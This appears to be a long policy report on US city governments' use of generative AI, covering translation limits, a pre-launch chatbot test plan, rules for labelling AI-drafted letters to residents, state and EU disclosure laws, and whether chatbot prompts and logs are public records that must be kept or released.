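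Legal language is a known weak point of AI translation. The National Center for State Courts cites a study of ChatGPT's translations of legal documents into Arabic. The researchers found imprecise legal terms and trouble with long sentences of several clauses, which left it unclear who was responsible for what. Newer models probably do better, but violation notices and letters ending someone's benefits are full of such sentences, and a misplaced condition can cost the recipient money.

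Sending everything to a professional translator would harm people too. If a water main breaks at six in the evening and the translation arrives the next day, some families will drink the water that night. Software can probably translate "Boil your water before you drink it," and a bilingual employee can check the translation in seconds. Advancing Justice – AAJC (2026), an Asian American civil rights organization, also considers AI suitable for lists of terms and concrete, straightforward instructions. It advises against using AI for text with personal information, or for translating between two languages such as Vietnamese and Arabic, for which less training material exists.

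The organization also recommends giving the tool a glossary of recurring terms and always assuming that it will make mistakes. A city translator could decide how to say "balance due" or "shutoff notice" in each language, and every department could use the list. San José's 311 service does something similar. The city says its translation software learns from pairs of already translated sentences about city services, in English, Spanish and Vietnamese.

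### A test plan before launch

A city about to launch a chatbot should start with questions that residents have really asked. It can take them from phone logs and emails, remove the names, and keep the spelling and grammar as they were, since New York's bot stumbled over word order. Staff should then add some that the logs may lack:

- follow-up questions, which contained slightly more errors in Canada's trial
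- questions about local controversies, like Peart's
- questions that the bot ought to decline
- questions that native speakers have written in the city's other main languages

The department responsible for each subject should write down the right answer before anyone sees the bot's. Its staff should then grade each reply as correct, incomplete, wrong or wrongly refused, and check whether the cited page supports it. If refusals didn't count, a bot could pass by declining every hard question. The vendor and the IT department shouldn't do the grading, because they want to launch. The testers should also ask some questions several times, in different words.

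The limits should depend on the harm a wrong answer could do. A single average can hide serious failures. A bot that gets 950 of 1,000 questions right scores 95%, but if all 50 errors fall among 100 questions about housing and wages, half of its answers on those subjects are wrong.

The number of questions matters as well. If a bot answers wrongly with probability *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* unrelated questions without a wrong answer is

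(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A bot that is wrong 5% of the time would answer 20 questions without an error about 36% of the time, so a clean result on 20 questions proves little. With 60 questions, the chance falls to about 5%. To be equally confident that the error rate is below 1%, the city needs about 300 questions and no wrong answers. Asking 60 questions in five wordings each isn't as good, because a bot that gets one version wrong will often get the others wrong too.

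For a city like Eastfield, the limits might look like this:

| Subject | Questions | Wrong answers allowed | If the bot fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Events, opening hours, trash days | 100 | 5 | Correct the source pages and test again |
| Permits and fees | 200 | 4 | Keep the bot off the subject until it passes |
| Housing, wages, benefits, fines | 300 | 0 | Give only a link and a phone number |
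| Emergencies | None | None | The bot always shows the emergency page |

Allowing no wrong answers is so strict that a bot that is wrong once in 200 answers would fail that part of the test nearly four times out of five. The city may then decide to give people a link and a phone number for those subjects. This is no great loss, because someone asking whether a landlord can refuse a voucher is better off being sent to the right office than getting an answer that is probably correct.

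Grading all 600 questions at five minutes each takes 50 hours, spread over several departments. New York reportedly spent nearly $600,000 on the foundations of its bot. Later rounds should go faster because the model answers already exist, but the city should replace some questions each time and keep them from the developers, who could otherwise tune the bot to the test.

After launch, staff should grade a random sample of real conversations every week. They should rerun the whole test whenever the vendor changes the model or the city adds a new set of sources, as New York did with its 311 articles. After a smaller change, they can repeat only the affected questions. For example, when the federal government announced its budget in November 2025, Canada's team added instructions for the topic within the hour and tested questions as soon as the budget pages went up. If Eastfield's council raises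 the permit fee one night, someone should ask the bot about it the next morning.

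## Telling residents that AI was used

Disclosure means telling readers that AI helped produce a text. People who open a city's chatbot usually know that software is answering, but someone who gets an email from Public Works can't tell whether an employee wrote it. A chatbot disclaimer is a simple kind of disclosure, because nobody has checked the answer and the reader ought to know that. Cities find it harder to decide what to tell people about a letter that AI drafted and an employee read, perhaps changed, and sent.

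### How much AI calls for a label

Each city has to decide how much of the writing AI can do before the city must tell readers. Seattle's 2023 policy required employees to credit the AI system when its text was "used substantively in a final product", and POL-211 keeps the same test. Employees may struggle to apply it, since "substantively" could refer to the amount of AI text or to its importance. In a long letter about parking, for example, the sentence stating the permit fee is a small share of the words but contains most of the substance. Seattle IT makes employees who use Copilot Chat responsible for attribution and for checking the output.

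The Seattle Public Library's *Library Use of Artificial Intelligence* is more specific about light use. It exempts AI changes to spelling, grammar, usage or style from disclosure unless they are substantial or significantly alter the nature of the original. For computer code, the library also requires the name of the responsible employee, and its sample credit ends "reviewed for accuracy by Mike Wallace". A similar line in a letter would tell the resident whom to contact.

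The City of San José requires staff to cite AI when it generated the whole text, as it often does with translations, transcripts and chatbot answers, or when the tone reads more like AI than like the city. The tone rule typically doesn't apply to text that staff have edited, and the city expects them to edit. In the city's example, an employee credits ChatGPT for a tweet posted almost exactly as the tool wrote it, emojis included.

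San José supplies different labels for unreviewed and reviewed AI text. If nobody had a chance to review the text, the label reads "This text is generated by AI and may contain errors", followed by a warning not to use it as an official source. If staff reviewed the text but it still sounds like AI, the label reads "Text drafted with Generative AI, fact-checked by City of San José staff", with a note about the sources for facts and figures.

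If the labeling rule depends on style, an employee can get an entire reply from ChatGPT, take out the stock phrases and send it without a label. A colleague who leaves the phrases in has to add one, even though the content of both letters came from ChatGPT. This doesn't fit the city's own reason for citing AI, which is that residents should know when material comes from AI even though staff have vetted it.

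In the first-page summary of its guidelines, San Francisco tells staff always to disclose AI use that "contributes to public-facing or sensitive work". The detailed rule is narrower and requires a direct notice to affected people when AI "substantially contributed to the work product". The notice must be in plain language and in several languages, give the tool's name and version, mention that city staff reviewed the content, and offer a contact for questions, appeals or corrections. The city's template opens with "This content was generated with the assistance of" and the tool's name, and links to versions in Spanish, Chinese and Tagalog.

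The contact is the most useful part of this notice, because a reader who doubts a fee can ask about it. Almost no readers will need the version number. Staff are also asked to cite AI content they paraphrase, quote or incorporate as they would any outside source, with recommended details such as the prompt, the date and a link to the session. Citations like these suit a research report better than an email to a resident about a streetlight.

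The City of Cambridge (2025) requires disclosure when AI "significantly contributed" to public-facing or sensitive work. Staff must name the tool and its version and state that city staff reviewed and approved the content, though the sample credit line omits the version. They don't have to list a contact. Cambridge and San Francisco both drafted parts of their guidelines with AI and credited it at the end. San Francisco gave the model and the month (GPT-4o, June 2025), while Cambridge named only Microsoft 365 Copilot.

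Rules for pictures are stricter. Seattle requires attribution for every AI image and video, and San José wants the citation in every frame, even after heavy editing. Melissa Morin, Bellingham's communications director, told Sanford that she would be much less comfortable publishing an AI image without disclosure than AI text, because staff don't check or manipulate images "in the same way". By that reasoning, disclosure depends on how much control staff had, so a letter that an employee barely checked or changed would need a label too.

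### Boston's change of approach

Boston started with the broadest rule. In 2023, Garces told employees to disclose AI use in a footer, with the type and version of the model, "even when you use AI minimally". He said disclosure builds trust and might help other people catch errors. One sample line was "This description was generated by ChatGPT 3.5 and edited by Santiago Garces", which lets readers know which tool was used and whom to hold responsible.

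The main text of the City of Boston's 2026 policy contains no general duty to disclose AI use. It makes employees responsible for their work and its effects on residents, and bans "false, misleading, or deceptive content". Advice on particular tasks is in separate Use Case Guidelines, which the policy strongly encourages employees to review but does not require them to follow. An employee who sends an unlabeled AI letter therefore breaks no rule in the policy itself, unless the missing label could be considered deceptive. That reading is possible, but it probably wouldn't occur to an employee with many emails to answer.

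Boston still requires employees to tell people about AI in one setting. They must get informed consent from everyone present before using AI, even a city tool, to take or summarize meeting notes. A resident must therefore be told about AI note-taking when meeting an official, but may not be told if the same official uses AI to answer their email. The consent rule probably has more to do with recording people's words than with disclosing AI use, though emails also contain residents' words.

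Other cities may still copy Boston's older rule. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policies and Resources for Local Governments*, from MRSC, a nonprofit that advises local governments in Washington State, lists Boston's 2023 guidelines among its examples but not the 2026 policy.

### Washington's advice and two cities that differ

Washington State's 2023 guidelines recommend the most disclosure. Sanford reports that they call for labels on all AI-generated content used in government business, with the model, the exact prompt and the name of the person who reviewed the output. The guidelines apply to state agencies, though MRSC considers them useful for local governments. The City of Olympia's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2025) lists them as a reference. Sanford found little sign that officials labeled published documents as the guidelines advise.

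Everett and Bellingham were both writing their own AI policies in 2025. Everett planned to recommend citing AI used for "more than mere language refinement", while Bellingham was unsure it needed any such rule. Burdick, Bellingham's IT director, argued that employees who review a chatbot's output before sending it take responsibility for the content, so there is nothing to disclose. When Sanford asked Mayor Lund whether the public should have a right to know that a message is AI-generated, she wasn't sure.

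Seven of the ten guiding principles in Bellingham's draft AI policy appeared to come partly from ChatGPT, which an IT employee had been asking about AI policy for more than a year. One line, which ChatGPT had written almost word for word, committed the city to encouraging AI "while maintaining transparency, accountability, and respect for citizens' privacy and rights". Burdick said that staff had vetted the output with a lot of back-and-forth, and there is no reason to doubt it. But council members and union leaders who read the promise of transparency might have wanted to know that ChatGPT had helped write it.

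### The snowplow reply under each rule

ChatGPT wrote all but four words of the email that Bre Garcia received about the snow on her street. For comparison, suppose that an Eastfield employee writes a reply about a broken streetlight and runs it through Grammarly, a writing assistant that Seattle also uses. The software fixes two commas and changes "it's" to "its". The rules give these answers, leaving aside that some of them bind only their own city's staff:

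| Rule | Snowplow reply | Proofread letter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seattle | Credit the AI system | No credit |
| San José | Label, since the text is almost entirely AI's | No label |
| San Francisco | Direct notice with tool, version, staff review and contact | No notice under the detailed rule, though the summary is broader |
| Cambridge | Label with tool, version and staff review | No label under the main rule, but a quick guide also covers "AI-assisted" work |
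| Washington State guidelines | Label with model, full prompt and reviewer | Unclear, because the rule covers "AI-generated" content |
| Boston, 2023 | Footer with the model | Footer, even for minimal use |
| Boston, 2026 | No general duty | No general duty |
| Everett | Citation recommended | No citation |
| Bellingham, on Burdick's argument | No label, if the official evaluated the text | No label |

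The letter that AI only proofread is the easier case. Boston's 2023 rule would put a footer on it. Most office software now includes some kind of AI, so a rule that counts every use would label nearly everything, and residents would soon stop reading the labels. The later rules sensibly exclude proofreading, although Cambridge and San Francisco should make their summaries agree with their main text.

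The cities differ more seriously over the snowplow reply, and their labels create a problem. Garcia would read on San José's label that staff had fact-checked the text, and on San Francisco's that staff had reviewed it for accuracy. Either statement would have been false if the Bellingham official read the draft and sent it without asking Public Works which streets the plows had reached. An employee who adds a standard label without doing the work it describes misinforms the resident about how the reply was reviewed.

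Garcia would have learned the most under Washington's guidelines, because the label would have included the official's prompt. She could have seen that the official had decided on the answer before ChatGPT wrote anything, and she might have argued with it. Few communications offices would want to print a prompt like that at the bottom of an email. A full prompt can also be longer than the letter, and this one contained Garcia's complaint. But an official who has to show the resident the prompt would write a better one.

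The replies a careful city would send fall between these two letters. For the reworked snowplow reply, AI wrote a draft from a list of facts, and an employee then added to it by hand. San José would probably not require a label, because an employee edited the text and it no longer sounds like AI. San Francisco probably would, because AI produced much of the wording. Everett would recommend a citation. In Seattle, the answer depends on what "substantively" means, and two employees in the same office could reasonably disagree about that.

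### Does a reviewed letter need a label?

Burdick argues that cities don't need to label text drafted with AI, because AI is like any other ghostwriter. Nobody prints "drafted by an intern" at the bottom of a mayor's letter, and readers accept this because they can see from the signature who is responsible for the text. On this view, how the first draft was written is an internal matter, and AI needs a label no more than spell checkers, templates or paragraphs reused from last year's letter.

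A label saying that AI was used could even weaken responsibility. An employee may feel that the label excuses an error, and a resident may wonder whether the city means what it has written. The label also doesn't show whether a letter is accurate. A letter that AI drafted from the current fee schedule may be more reliable than one that a tired employee wrote from memory, and labeling only the AI letter would then lead residents to doubt the more reliable one.

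These are good points about letters that only have to state a fact. But people who complain, grieve or ask for an exception also want a person to have read what they wrote. An aide who ghostwrites a reply satisfies that wish without anybody mentioning it, because the aide has to read the letter and think about it for at least a few minutes. An employee with a chatbot can draft a reply without doing either. An official who takes responsibility for the text still hasn't answered Garcia's question, whether anybody seriously thought about what she wrote. The comparison with ghostwriting fails there, because the reader of an unreviewed AI letter may be mistaken about whether anybody did the thinking, not just about who did it.

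Burdick's argument also applies only if an employee evaluated the text, and residents can't see whether that happened. The exemption is therefore easiest to claim when nobody checked the text. The four words added to the snowplow reply, for example, are weak evidence of a review.

Agencies that award grants also have an interest in knowing when a city has used AI. Everett used ChatGPT for large parts of a $7 million federal housing application. Jai Jaisimha, a co-founder of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI regulation, told Sanford that he hoped such agencies would at least require applicants to disclose AI use. The National Institutes of Health went further in July 2025, announcing that it would not consider applications that AI had substantially developed because it was worried about volume and fairness. Mayor Franklin knew of no similar rule at the housing department that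 would have required Everett to mention ChatGPT, and a reviewer there had no way of knowing that the 23 letters of support came mostly from one chatbot.

A workable rule would base disclosure on the reader's interest. Routine factual answers need no label if an employee has checked them against the source. When AI has written most of a reply to a complaint, the city should either disclose that or have a person write the reply. In doubtful cases, an employee can imagine the label at the bottom of the letter. If it would embarrass the city, a person probably needs to do more work on the letter before it goes out.

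### What disclosure does to trust

Garces expected disclosure to build trust. The experiments point the other way, at least for the person who discloses.

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which participants judged people and organizations that did or did not disclose using AI. The tasks ranged from writing messages to analysis and art, and those being judged included supervisors, professors, analysts and investment funds. Participants consistently placed less trust in those who disclosed using AI. Schilke and Reimann attribute this to a loss of legitimacy, meaning that participants considered work done with AI less proper by the standards they expected of that job.

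The loss of trust persisted with different wordings of the disclosure, whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and even when participants already knew that AI was involved. People who liked technology and thought AI was accurate penalized disclosure less, but they still penalized it. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI than when people disclosed it themselves.

Most of this work concerned workplaces and businesses. Residents can't switch to another Public Works department the way a client can leave a designer who uses AI, and they may hold a government to a higher standard of candor. The effect probably goes in the same direction for cities, but its size could easily differ.

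Kreps and Jakesch (2023) studied AI replies from legislators in *Can AI communication tools increase legislative responsiveness and trust in democratic institutions?* They found that people could receive AI letters well when a human oversaw them, and that such letters compared favorably with the generic automatic replies that legislators' offices already send. However, letters from a poorly performing system could damage confidence. Constituents who write to Congress often wouldn't have received a personal letter anyway, but a resident who used to get two honest lines from a Public Works supervisor would lose that personal reply if AI wrote it instead.

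Readers can react to the AI wording, to a label disclosing it, and to learning about the AI from somebody else. Zhang and Nie's rewriting experiment measured only the effect of the wording, because participants didn't know about the AI. They gave higher ratings to the text with AI wording. Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use lowers trust, and that exposure by someone else lowers it further. So the wording itself doesn't put readers off, and many like it until they learn that it came from AI.

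Two real cases fit this pattern. Vanderbilt's message after the Michigan State shooting disclosed that AI was used, and that disclosure set off the anger. The city didn't tell Garcia it had used AI, and she became more unhappy with the city when she found out from reporters.

A cynical official could draw a lesson from these findings. Suppose that disclosure costs *d* points of trust, exposure costs *x*, and the chance of exposure is *q*. Staying silent then costs *q* × *x* on average, so silence is cheaper whenever

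*q* < *d* ÷ *x*.

If a city loses twice as much trust when its AI use is exposed as when it discloses it, then staying silent preserves more trust on average for any letter with less than an even chance of being exposed. That covers nearly every letter. But this calculation leaves out that one exposed letter casts doubt on all the others from the same office, and that a records request can expose many letters at once, as it did in Washington. More importantly, a city shouldn't try to get as much trust as possible. A resident is right to trust a letter less after learning that AI wrote it and nobody called the plow supervisor.

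### What a city could test

A city could test how its residents react by adding an AI label to a random half of its AI-drafted, staff-checked replies and asking every recipient whether the answer was satisfactory. Because the letters are otherwise the same, any difference in satisfaction comes from the label. To measure the effect of AI wording, the city would compare unlabeled AI drafts with letters that staff wrote without AI.

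The difficulty is the number of replies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two shares near *p*, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

answers. If roughly two thirds of residents are satisfied and the city wants to detect a drop of five percentage points, that comes to about 1,400 answers per group, or 2,800 altogether. A city that sends 1,000 replies a month and hears back from one resident in ten would need 28 months. By then, its residents might feel quite differently about AI. A group of cities could finish much sooner, and the GovAI Coalition would be a natural organizer.

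Comparing different labels would be even more useful. San Francisco's notice includes a contact and San José's does not, and residents may react to them differently.

### Writing a label that helps the reader

Most of the sample labels are about the tool. Residents are more likely to care where the facts came from, who checked them and whom to call. The reworked snowplow reply might end like this:

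> I used Copilot to help word this email. The plowing times come from our street log, and I checked them with the supervisor on duty.

A note disclosing AI use works only if it appears above the name and phone number of the person who sent the letter. Employees can write the note only if it is true, and each has to write their own, which makes it harder to paste onto a letter that nobody checked. San Francisco would also want the Copilot version and translations, and a link could supply both.

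Cities can also disclose their AI use by listing the tools on their websites. San Francisco keeps an inventory of its AI systems under a city ordinance, and Boston also has an inventory. According to Cities Today's *Seattle approves Copilot for city staff*, Seattle has promised a register, along with an AI hub and an AI officer who is to serve as "a public point of accountability". A register helps a reporter or council member find out which products the city uses. Garcia can't learn from it whether one of them wrote her letter, so a register can supplement labels on individual messages but not replace them.

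### What the law requires in the United States

MRSC notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal regulation of AI. Whether a city must legally disclose its use of AI depends mostly on the state it is in, and many state rules apply only to state agencies.

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute House Bill 1170* (2026), which the governor signed on March 24, covers government agencies that offer an AI system "intended to interact with consumers". An agency must tell each consumer, before or at the time of the interaction, that they are interacting with AI. The notice must be conspicuous and in plain language, and it may not use a "dark pattern", meaning a design that misleads users. An agency can provide the notice through a link to another page, but must provide it even when any reasonable person would realize that the system is AI. Cities in Washington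 do not have to comply until February 1, 2027.

The act doesn't define "government agency", but the groups that advise cities assume the term includes cities. The Association of Washington Cities' *Action needed* (2026) explains that the association had stayed out of the debate until a Senate committee added local governments in February. The association then urged the House to reject the Senate's version as an unfunded mandate, but the House passed it on March 11 by 55 votes to 38.

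Adding a notice takes little work, since one line above a chat window would do. Finding all the systems that need one may take longer. The act's definition of AI includes speech and natural language processing, so it could cover chatbots, phone menus that understand spoken requests, and search boxes that write answers. Systems that may need a notice in Seattle include a chatbot the construction department is testing to route permit questions to the right team, and one the police department plans to experiment with for taking crime reports.

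The duty doesn't cover staff letters. A resident who gets an email that an employee drafted with ChatGPT is corresponding with the employee, not interacting with an AI system. On a plain reading, Bellingham could send the snowplow reply again in February 2027 without disclosing the use of AI.

Another part of the act will require companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users to embed data on origin in images, audio and video that those systems create or materially alter. The definition of generative AI used for this requirement leaves out text, so a city's press release may include a picture with a hidden record of its origin but text without one.

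The state's 2023 guidelines and its 2025 AI policy, by contrast, apply to state agencies. California's Senate Bill 896 of 2024 also applies to state agencies, not cities. It requires agencies that use generative AI to communicate directly with people about government services and benefits to include a disclaimer and a way to reach a human employee. San Francisco has chosen to adopt similar requirements.

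Some disclosure laws for particular services can apply to local staff. San Francisco warns its employees that California's Assembly Bill 3030 may cover some of their messages. The law requires health providers to put a disclaimer on AI-generated messages about a patient's clinical information, with instructions for reaching a person, unless a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message. Washington lawmakers have also enacted a measure on disclosing AI use by law enforcement, according to the state Attorney General's Office. Transparency was one of the issues in the complaint about the Seattle police sergeant who used ChatGPT for emails. Axios reports that the watchdog's interim director, Bonnie Glenn, wanted the department to state whether officers may use AI, under what conditions and for what purposes.

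### The European rule on published text

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires organizations, including city governments, to disclose when they have used AI to generate or manipulate text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They don't have to disclose this if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the starting date. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving makers of existing AI systems more time to add machine-readable marks to their output, but it did not propose postponing the duty on those who publish text.

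The exception puts Burdick's argument into law but requires both conditions to hold, so a European city can't skip the label merely because its name is on the page. If a city uses AI to summarize its council meetings and posts the summaries automatically, it takes responsibility for its website, but nobody has reviewed the text, so the summaries need a label. If a clerk checks each summary against the minutes, they don't need one. A city that relies on the exception should be able to show that the clerk made these checks, and a quick glance at the screen would be a poor basis for claiming it.

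Article 50 also requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people, such as chatbots, so that those people know they are dealing with AI, except where that is obvious from the circumstances. Washington's rule for its agencies is stricter in that it has no such exception.

The rule on text would not have helped Garcia either, because it covers text published to inform the public, not a letter to one resident. She found out only because ChatGPT had stored the official's request and Washington's public records law allowed reporters to ask for it.

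## Keeping and releasing prompts and drafts

With another tool, or in another state, the reporters who obtained the prompt behind Bre Garcia's snowplow reply might have gotten nothing.

A public record is material that a government makes or receives in public business. The law requires the government to keep it and usually to release it on request. A retention schedule officially lists how long a government must keep each kind of record. Legislators wrote these laws with letters and files in mind, and archivists, attorneys general and city lawyers are now working out how they apply to chat logs.

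### Why a prompt can be a public record

North Carolina's public records law covers documents that a government has "made or received" in connection with public business. *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* (2026), published by Coates' Canons at the University of North Carolina School of Government, says the law covers both chatbot prompts and outputs, because an employee makes the prompt and receives the output. The city must release them on request unless an exception applies, and may destroy them only as its retention schedule allows.

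Florida's law has almost the same wording. The Florida League of Cities' *Legal 101* counts prompts, drafts, chat logs and outputs as records if they document city business.

Washington State has one law on keeping public records and another on releasing them. On keeping records, Washington State Archives' *Are Generative AI Interactions Public Records?* (2024) says that both inputs and outputs are public records whenever the chat relates to public business. The law on release covers any writing about government that an agency has "prepared, owned, used, or retained". In *Belenski v. Jefferson County* (2015), a Washington court applied it to logs that a county's computers had generated automatically as employees used the internet. Schwabe, Williamson & Wyatt's *Navigating the Digital Tide*, written by a law firm for the state's ports, argues that if an automatic log is a public record, a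 prompt an employee deliberately typed might be one too.

California defines a public record much as Washington does. In *Public Records Act Meets AI*, Choi (2026) applies the definition's verbs to AI chats. Employees prepare prompts and use outputs, and a log may be retained, even if by a vendor. Choi expects the law to cover AI content used in city business, but in April treated the point as untested. A California city had recently received a request for its "generative AI records". San Francisco tells staff only that their chats "may constitute public records".

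Companies store most chat logs on their own servers, and a city might argue that it can't release records it doesn't have. A North Carolina court rejected a similar argument in 2023. Charlotte had hired the accounting firm Ernst & Young to survey its council members. The answers existed only on the firm's website, and the city argued that it did not possess them. The Court of Appeals ruled that a legal right to obtain the answers was enough, and the city's contract gave it that right for three years after the work ended. A city with a contract for Copilot or ChatGPT probably has a similar right to its logs. With a free account, that right may depend on the terms of service.

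### Where officials may withhold the logs

In Kentucky, by contrast, Louisville refused to release ChatGPT histories from the mayor's office. Josh Wood had asked in September 2025 for all histories since January 1, and the state Attorney General's *25-ORD-365* (2025) upheld the refusal in November.

Kentucky's open records law exempts preliminary drafts and notes. The attorney general's office compared prompts to the outlines and doodles on an employee's yellow pad, and treated them as notes that begin the drafting process. It exempted the outputs as drafts because Louisville's policy requires a person to review everything that AI produces, so an output can never be the city's final statement.

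Wood argued that typing into ChatGPT is a conversation with an outsider, which the exemption for staff deliberation shouldn't protect. The office replied that the logs recorded the use of a software tool and involved no outside person. Wood also argued that a draft loses its protection once the city adopts it. The office answered that the public can read the adopted text in the final document.

The reasoning about prompts is at least consistent. The state would probably also exempt a Kentucky mayor's email asking an aide to "tell her we had crews out", since it treats most messages between colleagues as notes. The reasoning about outputs is weaker because it relies on what the policy requires, not on what employees do. If a Louisville official sent a reply that ChatGPT had written except for four words, as happened in Bellingham, the resident could get the reply but not the log. In a footnote,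 the office left open whether a ChatGPT output could be a city's final action, but a requester would usually need the log to prove it.

Brummett (2026), in *"Preliminary" by Policy?*, considers the decision legally sound and advises agencies that want to release only finished documents to require human review, forbid copying and pasting, and define AI in their policies as help with drafting. Cities adopt review rules to catch errors, and in Kentucky the same rules now also help them withhold logs. Brummett adds that Kentucky agencies may not subvert the purpose of the law, and doubts that a policy alone would decide a case.

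Pennsylvania's independent Office of Open Records reached a similar result for state employees in February. WPSU's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials’ AI conversations may be limited* (2026) reports that the public broadcaster WITF had requested ChatGPT logs from more than two dozen agencies. Governor Josh Shapiro's office called the logs personal working papers and internal deliberations, and the records office largely agreed. Melissa Melewsky, a lawyer for the state's news media association, says each log is still presumed public until an agency proves an exemption applies. A press release that staff wrote with AI is public even if the log is exempt.

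Administrative offices issued the rulings in Kentucky and Pennsylvania, and courts could still disagree with them. The wording of state law may also explain less than it seems to about which records cities release. Washington's public records act also exempts frank discussion before a decision, as Brummett notes, yet Everett and Bellingham released thousands of pages.

### One email, five records

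In this example, Eastfield is in Washington State. The 66-year-old woman wrote on March 2 to ask whether she qualified for a discount on her water bill. On March 3 an employee pasted her question into Copilot Chat, got a draft with several errors, checked its five claims against city documents, and sent her a corrected letter.

The Washington State Archives' *Local Government Common Records Retention Schedule (CORE)* (2024) sets minimum retention periods for records in any format and has no entry for generative AI. The Archives' *How Long Do Generative AI Records Need to Be Kept?* (2024) advises agencies to ask what a chat was about and why it took place. A chat used as a sounding board has only transitory (short-lived) value. One that helped develop an ordinance falls under the retention period for developing ordinances.

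King County's *Records Management Guidance Generative AI* (2026) turns this into a simplified list of periods for the staff of the county that includes Seattle. Applied to Eastfield, the list gives roughly these results:

| Item | How long Eastfield must keep it | What a requester gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The woman's email | 3 years | The email, apart from anything the law exempts |
| The prompt | No fixed period, if it served only for drafting | The prompt, if it still exists |
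| The discarded draft | No fixed period | The draft, if it still exists |
| The final reply | 3 years | The reply |
| The list of checked claims | Not listed, but 3 years if filed with the reply | The list |

The woman can ask for all five, and so can a neighbor or a reporter.

The list of claims is the hardest to classify because it looks like drafting notes but is also the only proof that somebody opened the rate resolution. *Drafting and Editing*, part of the retention schedule of Western Washington University, which is public, allows staff to discard preliminary drafts they no longer need, unless a draft is evidence of outside consultation or due diligence. By that test, Eastfield should keep the list, and perhaps also the draft on which the employee crossed out 67 and wrote 65.

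Other kinds of messages fit two retention categories. King County treats "drafting and editing" as transitory but sets a two-year retention period for the development of media releases. An employee who works on a press release with Copilot is doing both, so the cautious reading is to keep the records for two years.

If Eastfield were in another state, the rules for keeping the email and the reply would change little. North Carolina's schedules also have a category for residents' comments, complaints and requests. The rules for the prompt and the draft would change more. North Carolina lets staff destroy many drafts after someone approves the final version, if the drafts are no longer needed to support the "analysis or conclusions" of the official record. Florida's league advises keeping quick prompts and draft letters until they are obsolete, superseded or no longer useful for administration,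 and keeping any log that supports a decision for as long as the case it belongs to.

All of these rules let an employee throw away a routine prompt fairly soon, but they differ on prompts that still exist when somebody requests them. A Washington city must search for the prompt and release it unless an exemption applies. In Kentucky, the attorney general's office has long held that officials may keep or destroy such notes "at will" and need not show them to anyone.

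### When the software deletes first

How long a city keeps a chat often depends on a software setting. San Francisco keeps Copilot Chat prompts and outputs for 30 days, the same as its Microsoft Teams messages, and ChatGPT Enterprise content for 90 days. The log of a letter drafted in ChatGPT Enterprise would therefore last three times as long as the log of the same letter drafted in Copilot Chat.

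Suppose Eastfield had the same settings. The woman applies for the discount, and her bill at the end of April doesn't include it. On May 10 she asks the city for all its records about her question. If the employee used Copilot Chat, the prompt and draft disappeared on April 2. If the employee used ChatGPT Enterprise, the city would have them until June 1. Residents often discover a mistake when the next bill or fine arrives, so 30 days may be too short a time to keep prompts and drafts.

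Deleting the chat on April 2 would probably be lawful, because it was only a drafting aid. It would not be lawful if she had requested it on March 25. Under Washington Administrative Code 44-14-03005, an agency may not destroy a record that somebody has requested, even one it was about to destroy legally, and unlawful destruction can be a crime. Eastfield's records officer would have had eight days to copy the chat or have the automatic deletion stopped. If the request sat in an inbox for two weeks, the chat would be deleted before anyone acted on it.

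King County also sets Copilot Chat to delete chats after 30 days, and tells staff that this setting is "not the same as legal retention requirements". The setting is based on the assumption that most chats are transitory. If an employee uses Copilot to develop a policy, the county has to keep the record for six years, so the employee must save it elsewhere before the chat is deleted. The county tells employees to open the chat, copy each prompt and each result separately, paste them into a document or email, and file it in the right category. Copilot can export a result directly to Word, but without the prompt.

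Few people with a full inbox will do this. If copying takes a minute per letter, a city that sends 1,000 AI-drafted replies a month would spend nearly 17 hours on it, a sixth of the 100 hours it was supposed to save after a quick review of the drafts. Copying only the 200 replies about money or services would take a little over three hours.

Keeping every chat forever would solve the problem of deletion, but the Washington State Archives calls it "a strategy for chaos", since a city would have to store and protect all those chats and search them whenever a request came in.

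Automatic deletion is a bigger mistake for a chatbot that residents use. A resident who tells the city's chatbot that his street has flooded twice has made a complaint, and Coates' Canons concludes that a North Carolina city would have to keep it like any other complaint. A vendor's default that clears conversations every month would delete it. A city should settle how long it will keep conversations in the contract, before the chatbot goes online.

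### Personal and free accounts

Employees can't avoid records law by using a personal account. The Washington State Archives treats an AI chat about agency business as a public record even on a personal account. Coates' Canons interprets North Carolina's law the same way, comparing such a chat to a work email sent from a private address.

A records officer can't easily search for chats in employees' individual accounts on several companies' websites. If an employee uses a chatbot without logging in and closes the tab, the record may be gone, which Schwabe, Williamson & Wyatt warns could amount to unlawful destruction. The Seattle monitoring test missed some unapproved AI tools, which shows that a city may not know where to look.

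The City of San José requires staff who use generative AI without a city-issued account to create an account with a work email address and use it only for work. An office can share an account, which also keeps the history available when somebody leaves. The city warns that if employees use personal devices or accounts anyway, those may be searched too.

San José also tells staff to opt out of data collection wherever they can, and says the system will then not keep what they enter. But the ChatGPT setting it describes, "Improve the model for everyone", affects model training and does not erase an employee's chat history. If opting out did stop the system from keeping entries, the advice would undermine the city's own retention rules.

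Seattle's earlier generative AI policy, which MRSC quotes, let the city buy only tools from which it could retrieve and export every prompt and output. A city can demand this much more easily before it signs a contract than after a reporter requests the records.

### Residents' details in the logs

The logs the reporters received included Garcia's complaint. Her email to Public Works was already a public record that anybody could request, but releasing the logs added a second copy among thousands of pages that strangers were reading for other reasons.

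Cities can redact material that the law exempts from disclosure. According to Sanford, Washington records officers blacked out parts of several logs, including performance reviews of Everett police staff, details a Bellingham detective had entered about an open case, and much of a chat containing computer code for tracking homeless camps, which could have exposed the city to hackers.

But many of the logs contained sensitive personal details that didn't meet the legal threshold for redaction, so the cities released them. The man who told Bellingham that he couldn't afford his utilities presumably didn't expect journalists to read it.

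Redaction also works only if the records officer recognizes what is sensitive. An email's sender and subject line help identify its contents, but a chat that begins with a question about a spreadsheet may mention a resident's medical problem halfway through. Rules against entering personal details protect residents even when the officer would miss something, because the city can't release details that staff never entered.

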